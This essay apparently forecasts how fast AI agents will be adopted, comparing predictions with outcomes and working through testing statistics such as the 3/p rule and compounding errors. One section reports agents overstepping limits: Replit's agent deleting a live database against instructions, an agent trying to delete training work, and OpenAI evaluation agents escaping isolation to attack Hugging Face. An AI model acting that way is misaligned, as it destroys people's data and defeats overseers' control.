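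Nolla's AI was prescribing for some patients in October, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but no results had appeared by early December. The pilot lasts 12 months from launch under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), so Utah will have to decide by about October 2027 whether to extend it. Under the agreement, the waiver is not an endorsement of the product.

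## Forecasts for AI agents and what has happened so far

AI agents that work in ordinary firms have a much shorter record than robotaxis or medical software. The best-known forecasts for them date from 2025, and by late 2026 only a few of the deadlines had passed. Agents already write much of the code in projects that use them, but they do far less in customer service, health care and the control of machines.

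### The year of agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025). Soon afterwards Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for users, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, called 2025 the "year of agents". Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* looked back on Altman's and Weil's forecasts a year later.

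Altman's prediction is hard to score because the words "may" and "first" make it compatible with many outcomes. Its claim about the workforce came true for programmers, some of whom were using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day by that autumn. There is little sign that agents changed companies' output. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) still reported no large effects on GDP or employment. That is weak evidence about individual companies, but Altman gave no figure that would allow a better test.

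thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, considers the "year of agents" defensible only for coding, and confusing even there. Much depends on the definition. Willison (2025), a programmer who had accepted the phrase just a day before he heard Karpathy reject it, noticed that Karpathy meant something close to an employee, while he used the word differently himself.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's forecast as missed, along with one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. Only one of the five forecasts the ledger has settled came true. That rate is a poor guide to AI forecasts in general, because the ledger deliberately collects the most prominent ones.

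OODA Loop reports that in mid-2025 the research firm Gartner expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024, and a third of business software to include agents by then. Gartner also expected firms to scrap more than 40% of their agent projects by 2027. The forecast about work decisions can't be checked because nobody counts them. The software forecast can be checked, but it measures availability rather than use, since a program "includes" an agent even if every customer leaves it switched off. The forecast of scrapped projects is the most useful of the three for building a reference class, because it covers failures, which adoption charts leave out.

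### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be the decade of agents. He said agents could not yet do the job of an employee or an intern because they lacked intelligence, could not operate a computer well, and did not remember what people told them from one day to the next. He thought that researchers could solve these problems but that it would be hard.

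He chose ten years largely by intuition, after some 15 years of watching other people's predictions about AI fail. He had also worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he later concluded that it could not have succeeded before language models existed. Fortune (2025) reports that he described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public ones. If he had his ten-year figure in mind, those public forecasts put agents one or two years away.

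Karpathy's main precedent was driverless cars. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986, and he had a perfect ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014, yet in 2025 he still considered the job unfinished. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a demonstration that works 90% of the time would need roughly seven to ten years to gain four more. Karpathy did not derive his ten-year forecast this way, but it is consistent with this estimate.

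He also expected code that a business depends on to need as much care as driving, because a mistake could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people build something casual by describing what they want.

Patel objected that much of the time spent on driverless cars went into teaching them to recognise what they saw and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes, and that language models already have a good deal of that ability. Karpathy was not sure how much of it they really have without further work. Patel also objected that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy accepted this and said that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

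That concession makes the comparison much weaker for office work and programming. The legal, insurance and social obstacles that Karpathy also mentioned remain, and they depend more on the task than on whether it is digital.

### What changed in December 2025

Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. On 26 December, ten weeks after the interview, he said that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (凤凰网, *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*, 2026). In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

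The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports an example he gave. He typed a request for a video analysis dashboard in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. Three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a later interview with the investment firm Sequoia, in which he said that he could not remember the last time he had corrected the agent. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which sells one of these agents, so his statements since then come from an interested party, but he had changed his mind before he joined.

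The two positions are compatible. In October he was forecasting an agent that a firm would hire instead of a person, and in February he still thought coding agents needed human direction and oversight. But anyone who had taken his October remarks as a forecast of when coding agents would become useful would have been wrong within three months. Forecasters can use the march of nines to estimate how long it will take before nobody needs to check an agent's work. A programmer who can run tests and discard bad results benefits from an agent long before that.

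Other forecasters were also too cautious about what agents could do. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. On 14 January 2026, when the best figure was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours. Going from 5 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings and going from 5 to 12 takes 1.3, so more than half of the year's expected progress had come in seven weeks. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

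Todd, who was on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The table lists some of the forecasts he scored and adds Altman's and Cotra's.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Cotra: 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by early March |
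| Most forecasters: AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Altman: agents change companies' output in 2025 | No large effect on GDP or jobs by October 2026 |

Forecasts of AI agents' abilities were mostly too slow, and so were forecasts of their modest, supervised use. Company leaders were too optimistic, but not by much. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months, taking one to three times as long as promised. Driverless-car companies have taken two to four and a half times as long as they promised, and those figures are still rising. If Todd's rule applied to Altman's forecast, agents would noticeably change companies' output between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

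The rule probably makes the leaders' forecasts look more accurate than they are. Todd was looking back over only 18 months, so he could not yet count a six-month promise that will take five years as ten times too early, only as unfulfilled. The same problem affected the averages of carmakers' promises.

### Who uses agents, and for what

The most detailed evidence on what agents do comes from Anthropic's usage logs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from firms that build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to rate each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent acted without explicit instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between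 October 2025 and April 2026.

| Type of work | Share of agent activity | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Nearly 50% of tool calls | People make about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it |
| Office documents and data analysis | About 20% of Claude Code sessions by April 2026, up from 10% in October 2025 | The typical session that produces an article contains one human prompt |
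| Customer service | At most a few percent of tool calls | Sorting customers' requests rates above 6 for autonomy |
| Health care | Not among the fields that Anthropic names | Showing patients' records rates 3.2 for autonomy |
| Physical control | Scattered examples | Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory rates 2.9 for autonomy |

Coding leads partly because the figures count tool calls. A programming task can involve dozens of small edits, each counted as a tool call, while an agent may settle a customer's complaint in three calls. The figures also cover only one company's models, and some of the riskiest actions may be tests or simulations. But the gap between half of all activity and a few percent is too large for these problems to fully explain.

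Few people work this way so far. According to 凤凰网, Karpathy's own rough guess is that about 20 million people, or one in 400 worldwide, use the most advanced models for complicated projects.

People who use AI agents for programming tend to loosen their supervision as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest tool calls but only 67% of the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

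In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans so that a person no longer has to approve each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. This counts as unsupervised operation, and it arrived less than a year after Karpathy's interview. Large companies kept the old default while their administrators reviewed the change. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

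In office work, how much people delegate seems to depend as much on the product as on the model. Anthropic (2026) compared people writing blog posts and articles in its chat product with people doing so in Claude Code. The typical chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session took a single request. The difference in delegation shrank but remained when both groups used the same model. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, but a forecaster should not assume that people's use of a chat window shows the most they would delegate.

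The trend towards handing over whole tasks has not been smooth either. According to Anthropic, tasks handed over whole made up 77% of business use through the programming interface in September 2025 and about half of use in the chat product, where the share fell to 45% by November. People can also hand over a whole task and still check the result, which is why most business use can be automated while 73% of tool calls still appear to involve a person.

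The logs say little about health care or physical control, for which Utah's prescribing pilots and the robotaxis remain better evidence.

### Were coding errors cheap to find and undo?

Christiano's objection to using driverless cars as a model for office work suggests that coding may have a head start because programmers can easily find and undo an agent's mistakes. Several of Anthropic's findings support this explanation.

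Claude Code is popular even though it often falls short. Only about 30% of sessions by software professionals end in verified success, which requires hard evidence such as a passing test, although nearly 90% of sessions that produce code succeed at least partly. Few people would ride in a car with that record. In sessions that produce code, each of the ten largest occupational groups has a success rate within seven percentage points of that of software professionals. This suggests that coding suits agents for reasons beyond the skill of professional programmers. The evidence is not strong, though, because the lawyers and managers in the sample are probably unusually keen.

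Anthropic also rated only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This low figure helps explain why firms tolerate mistakes, but it applies to single actions. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each. If irreversible actions were spread evenly at 0.8%, about 27% of such sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁴⁰). In reality they cluster in certain kinds of work, and most do no harm, but an agent that performs long tasks will still regularly take irreversible actions.

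People who approve each of an agent's actions catch few of its errors, which qualifies the claim that errors are easy to find. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

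Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers were not protecting their own code, so real programmers may do better. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each mode.

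Machines can easily find errors in code, and the errors are often easy to undo. People are much better at judging a plan than a stream of small actions. The same users who approve 97% of single requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A firm supervising agents in customer service or accounting would probably do better to review an agent's plan than to approve each step.

Other causes besides ease of checking also favor coding, and the evidence cannot separate their effects. Software engineers were the first to build agents, so they built them for their own work. Programmers can often start using an agent without legal approval. AI companies also train models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so automatic marking improves the models' ability as well as making their work easier to check. If this training is the main cause, progress in other work will speed up when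 developers find a way to mark it automatically, even if customers find it no easier to check.

### Exceptions in both directions

Hotel booking was not among the first jobs for agents, even though a wrong booking is a nuisance that the traveller can usually cancel. Weil had named it as an example for 2025. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, shows that agents were too unreliable. On a test of planning trips under several constraints at once, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and later systems with separate checking programs reached about 65%. Agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks on websites completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a long history.

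Most of these results come from older models, so they explain why the promise for 2025 failed better than they describe the agents of late 2026. They show that low stakes cannot make up for missing ability. The explanation fits customer service less well. Agents already sort requests with little instruction, and most sorting mistakes are easy to correct, yet customer service makes up at most a few percent of tool calls. As with medical secretaries, privacy rules and the need for an employer's permission may be holding up harmless work.

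Some risky work has moved quickly to AI agents, despite incidents in which agents deleted data or tried to delete training work. Operating software, which includes putting changes into live systems that customers depend on, rose from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions in seven months. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change the code. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a case of real data loss. At Anthropic, an agent once tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and delete hundreds of processors' worth of training work, but an automated check stopped it.

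Agents for software operations spread quickly despite the stakes because, as with Epic's sepsis alarm, somebody could authorise them without waiting for anyone else. A software company that lets an agent change its own servers makes the decision alone and bears much of the loss if something goes wrong. In a hospital pharmacy, the patient bears the loss, and the hospital has to satisfy a regulator and an insurer before it can take the risk. Software operations has so far led customer service in adopting agents, the reverse of what a forecaster would expect by judging only how bad an error would be.

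### What the 2026 incidents changed

Forecasters cannot tell from incident records how often agents fail. The registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues contains 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 92 of them the agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Among the registry's cases in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems caused real harm, compared with 8% of those involving systems that needed a person's approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference as strong evidence for supervision. Almost all the cases with human approval came from researchers who were demonstrating a weakness, and nobody knows how many agents of each kind were running without trouble.

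Single incidents can still change what companies and governments allow. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

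Cruise lost its robotaxi business after one accident, partly because it needed permits, and so regulators' trust, to operate. Firms need no permit to run a coding agent, so California had to go to court, which takes longer and may end in a fine rather than an order to stop. If the state wins, developers of agents and their insurers will have a reason to demand more testing before release. Agents would then wait longer for approval even in work that no regulator licenses.

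Anthropic made a narrower change. In October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Thirteen days after that report, it still announced that the automated check would replace human approval by default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams.

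The suspension also makes forecasting harder. When developers test an agent only on copies of websites, they get no record of how it performs on real ones, where pages change without warning and a mistaken action affects strangers. If other companies follow, published test results will be less informative about how agents behave in ordinary use, and forecasters will have to rely more on logs from customers who already run them.

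## How much testing a safety-critical task demands

Whether firms learn about an agent's errors from tests or from logs of live use, they need enough cases to conclude that harmful errors are rare. A forecaster can quickly calculate the number of cases needed from how rare the errors must be, then use it to estimate part of the wait for permission without comparing agents with any earlier technology.

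### The 3/p rule

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and that the tasks are independent of one another. It has a 1 − *p* chance of completing one task cleanly, and a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* tasks cleanly. When *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−np). A tester can choose *n* so that an agent this bad would produce a clean run no more than 5% of the time:

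e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3/*p*

If the agent completes 3/*p* tasks without a harmful error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below *p*, because an agent with an error rate of *p* or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20. The probability that the agent is safe also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

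The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 90% and calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5%. Short demonstrations prove little, since a robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 might still fail 13.9% of the time, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics.

Many safety tests of AI models are also too short to detect rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer, but the largest of the eight test suites the paper examines has 2,100.

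### Cars and the 275 million miles

The best-known use of this rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year and would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

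That distance is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over the same distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. The table shows the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated and how long 100 cars would take to drive each one.

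| What the testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

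The human benchmark also moves. Americans had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and about 1.20 in 2024.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Regulators did not wait for such proof. Waymo's cars have now driven over 300 million miles, but they were already carrying the public without a driver in a Phoenix suburb in 2020, when the total was far smaller. A forecaster who had added 12.5 years of testing to her predicted date would have been much too late. The calculation gives the time needed to prove a particular claim, but regulators may accept a weaker one, such as a claim about crashes and injuries.

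### The same calculation for an agent

To show that its refund agent makes fewer than one harmful error in 10,000 tasks, a retailer would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a harmful error. At 1,000 tasks a day, that takes 30 days. Thirty copies of the agent, each handling past complaints at that speed, would finish in a day. A car can't be tested this way, because each mile takes a real vehicle and real time, and puts strangers at risk.

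Judging the results may take longer than producing them. If an employee needs two minutes to decide whether a refund was correct, checking 30,000 refunds takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. When a computer can check the results, as with much programming, this delay almost disappears.

The agent also has to be much better than the required standard to be likely to pass the test. An agent that makes one harmful error in 30,000 tasks is three times as good as the retailer requires, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a harmful error. To have a 90% chance, it must make only about one in 285,000 tasks. If the test produces one harmful error, the retailer needs about 47,000 tasks in total to support the same claim, and with two errors it needs about 63,000.

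One harmful error in 10,000 doses would be a poor standard for a hospital pharmacy. If the pharmacy releases 1,000 doses a day, an agent that just meets that standard would make a harmful error every ten days. Showing that an agent makes fewer than one a year takes about 1.1 million doses without a harmful error, or three years at the same pace. In general, showing that an agent errs less than once in a given period takes about three such periods without an error at the same volume. Hospitals can shorten the testing by pooling their records, and 36 similar hospitals could collect three years of evidence in a month.

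Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety standards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the US aviation regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving that rate through flights without such an error would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340 years of nonstop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Aircraft engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and add backups. This is much harder for an AI agent because nobody can list all the ways it could fail.

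### What breaks the calculation

The rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the retailer builds its 30,000 test cases by rewording 300 real complaints 100 times each. If the agent treats every version of a complaint alike, the retailer has only 300 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out only error rates above 1%, instead of those above 0.01%. *Physical AI* raises the same problem for robots, whose trials may share a setup or an operator.

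A model update can mean that testing has to start over, because the evidence concerns the old version. If a new model arrives every few months, a retailer with 1,000 refunds a day can finish its 30-day test before the next one, but a pharmacy that needs three years of error-free doses cannot. The pharmacy could keep the old model and give up the improvements, or find out which changes are small enough for the old evidence to still count. The FDA has published final guidance on how makers of AI medical devices can plan such changes in advance. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 on whether evidence stays valid over time.

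A single error rate also doesn't show how bad the errors are. Paying a customer $5 too much and sending the whole customer list to a stranger are both errors, but a test of 30,000 tasks would probably miss the second if it happened once in 200,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can look good for an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time.

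The test may also omit some conditions that the agent will meet. If 2% of real complaints are of a kind missing from the test, and the agent makes a harmful error in one in 100 of these, its overall error rate is at least one in 5,000. That is twice the rate that the test appeared to rule out, and more cases of the kinds already tested would not reveal it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents, warns that these depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

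### Compounding errors in long tasks

An agent's reliability at single steps can be misleading about how well it does whole tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task without error only 61% of the time, and a 69-step task less than half the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 50 steps 95% of the time. To fail at only one 50-step task in 10,000, it must fail at no more than one step in 500,000.

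These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents do better than this in some tests. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave agents chains of linked office-software requests. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them one at a time, which implies a 35% success rate on chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last answer and the earlier results that affect later ones. The rest may reflect real competence.

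*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often could not recover after the first one. Some of this may be because hard tasks cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's software tests were fitted well by a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks has a half-life of one hour, so it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

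The same paper objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and 60% in each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are hard. It succeeds at 65% of one-hour tasks, 48.5% of two-hour tasks and about 40% of three-hour tasks. Each extra hour appears to add less risk, although the hourly risk within any single task never changes. A forecaster who needs the success rate for a four-hour job should therefore find tests of four-hour jobs rather than extrapolate from shorter ones.

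### The cost of each extra nine

Agents need very high reliability partly because errors compound. Karpathy's "march of nines" is the claim that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much work as going from 90% to 99%, but would prevent only nine errors in every 1,000 tasks instead of 90. Firms have little reason to pay for the later nines where errors cost little. Even if the development work stays constant, proving each nine takes ten times as many error-free tasks as proving the one before. The table assumes that developers need two years for each nine after 90%, which is close to what Karpathy reported from Tesla.

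| Reliability | Years to build, starting from 90% | Clean tasks to prove it | Time to prove it at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 99.9% | 4 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 99.99% | 6 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 99.999% | 8 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 3 million | 8 years |

Up to about 99.999% reliability, building the system takes longer than testing it. Beyond that, proving each additional nine of reliability takes longer than building a system that achieves it, unless many sites share the testing.

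METR's data allow a rough check of the two years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task models complete half the time doubled every 207 days, and the length they complete 80% of the time doubled every 204 days. In Ord's original model, each doubling halves the chance of failing at a given short task. Cutting that chance to a tenth takes 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months, which fits Karpathy's experience surprisingly well. If the failure rate falls during a task, as Ord now thinks, the same data imply that this would take 25 to 38 months.

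This check is better evidence that each nine takes equal time than that each takes equal effort, since AI companies' spending grew enormously over the same years. The pace has also probably quickened since early 2025. A more serious limitation is that the data only cover success rates up to 80%. METR did not have enough tasks to measure rates as high as 95%, so we cannot tell from its data whether the later nines arrive on schedule.

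On Ord's original model, an agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. METR's early 2026 estimate of 12 hours for the 50% length would then put the 99% length at about ten minutes. The real figure is probably lower, because METR found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% length, while the model predicts about three times.

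### Measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability improves as fast as ability. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two tests, a set of 165 research and file-handling questions and a simulated airline service desk with 26 usable tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains at the service desk and hardly any on the general questions.

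For forecasting a refund agent, the detailed results matter more than the overall score. The agents handled tool failures well but often made mistakes when the researchers rephrased a request. At the service desk, their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models broke fewer rules and judged their own confidence better, but were not much more consistent from one run to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

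These results are a reason not to assume that better models are automatically more dependable, but they do not refute the march of nines. The score for consistent outcomes is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, and one that improves to four successes in five drops to 0.36, so consistency can stagnate while failures fall. The airline test was also too small to distinguish two nines from four, because an agent that never failed in 26 tasks run five times each could still have a failure rate of 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow diffusion, worked on the study, and other researchers might have weighted its measures differently.

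*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right on every try and every variant, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

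The gap shows that success on one try is a poor predictor of how well a model will work unsupervised. But the errors don't seem to be random. Four tries at each of four variants would make 16 answers, and a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time if its errors were independent. The measured figure is much higher, which suggests that failures cluster in particular questions. A firm that can identify those questions can send them to a person. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions, so a pharmacy might let an agent read typed orders before letting it read photographs of labels.

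The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong. It also tests single answers, whereas agents do longer tasks in which errors have more chances to accumulate.

### What shortens the testing

Developers can use simulation to concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose a pharmacy wants fewer than one harmful error in a million prescriptions, and that harmful errors can occur only in the one prescription in 1,000 that involves a risky combination of drugs. The agent then needs an error rate below one in 1,000 on those cases. Showing this takes 3,000 simulated cases without a harmful error, instead of 3 million ordinary prescriptions. The smaller test is not enough if the pharmacy has overlooked another kind of dangerous case, or if the simulated patients differ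 from real ones in ways that matter.

Running the agent beside a human tests it on real cases without extra risk. The agent and a pharmacist each decide what to do with a prescription, but only the pharmacist's decision takes effect. The pharmacist should decide without seeing the agent's answer, because people who merely approve an agent's actions catch few of its mistakes. If the agent and the pharmacist disagree on 2% of 30,000 prescriptions, someone has to review only 600 cases. This review will miss cases where both make the same error.

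Staged limits let a firm start with weaker evidence and gather more as it goes. A retailer could allow refunds of up to $20 after 3,000 error-free cases and raise the limit to $100 after 30,000. Early stages provide little evidence on their own. Even if all of Utah's 250 pre-checked renewals in each group of medicines were correct, they could rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. A tester can also save time by checking results as they arrive and stopping when the answer is clear. *Physical AI* describes a method of this kind that cut the number of robot trials by up to 32%.

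Reversible actions can reduce the required testing most, because errors undone in time don't count as harmful. Suppose the retailer catches and undoes 95% of its agent's mistakes before they do harm. The agent can then make one mistake in 500 tasks and still cause harm only once in 10,000. The retailer needs 1,500 clean tasks to show that the agent's error rate is no higher than one in 500. It also needs to show that its checks catch 95% of mistakes, which it can do by planting 60 errors and catching all of them. That makes 1,560 trials instead of 30,000, though the retailer should run both tests somewhat longer, since either one could mislead it.

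The same logic helps explain why the FDA could accept a trial of 900 people for the retinopathy software. The next annual exam can often catch cases the software misses. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. A pharmacy can't take back a dose a patient has swallowed, but it can hold each dose for an hour while a separate check runs, so that an error caught in that hour only delays the dose.

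## Weighing the comparisons and writing the forecast

A forecaster can use the 3/*p* rule to work out how long it will take to prove that an agent is reliable, but not who has to accept the proof or whether anyone will ask for it. To judge those, she has to compare the task with earlier technologies. Most tasks resemble consumer software in some respects and safety-critical technology in others, so she needs to decide how much weight to give each comparison.

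### Seven questions about the task

The causes of delay in earlier technologies suggest seven questions. She should ask them about one action, such as paying a refund, rather than a whole occupation.

1. How bad is an error?
2. Can someone undo it?
3. Will a person or a machine catch it before it does harm?
4. Who bears the harm, and who takes the blame?
5. Whose permission does the agent need?
6. Does the agent need new equipment?
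7. How many trials a day can its developer run?

The fourth question matters because a firm might not adopt an agent even if it makes fewer errors than its staff. Lehner and Yeo (2025) explain why in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, using the hypothetical example of a clinic where AI helps radiologists find cancer. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease. Radiologists alone find 145 of them, and radiologists with the AI find 160. The AI leads the radiologists to find 25 cancers they would have missed without it, but also to miss 10 they would have found.

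Missed cancers lead to reviews and lawsuits, but nobody investigates a correct diagnosis, so Lehner and Yeo assume that the clinic discovers 80% of the misses that the AI caused and 1% of the cancers it helped to find. They give each outcome a value for the clinic, with a heavy penalty when a review finds that the doctor would have been right without the AI. If only the diagnoses count, the AI raises the clinic's average value per patient from 0.18 to 0.40. With the penalty included, the value falls to 0.15, so the clinic does better without a tool that would help its patients. The numbers are invented, and a smaller penalty would reverse the result. But the argument explains why hospitals may hold an agent to a higher standard than their staff, and why a retailer has less reason to, since it keeps the savings from its refund agent and also pays for the mistakes.

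### Four tasks

The table lists answers to the questions for four tasks and gives each task an illustrative weight for the comparison with consumer software. The comparison with safety-critical technology gets the remaining weight, so the two add up to 1.

| | Writing code | Paying refunds | Renewing prescriptions | Running a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
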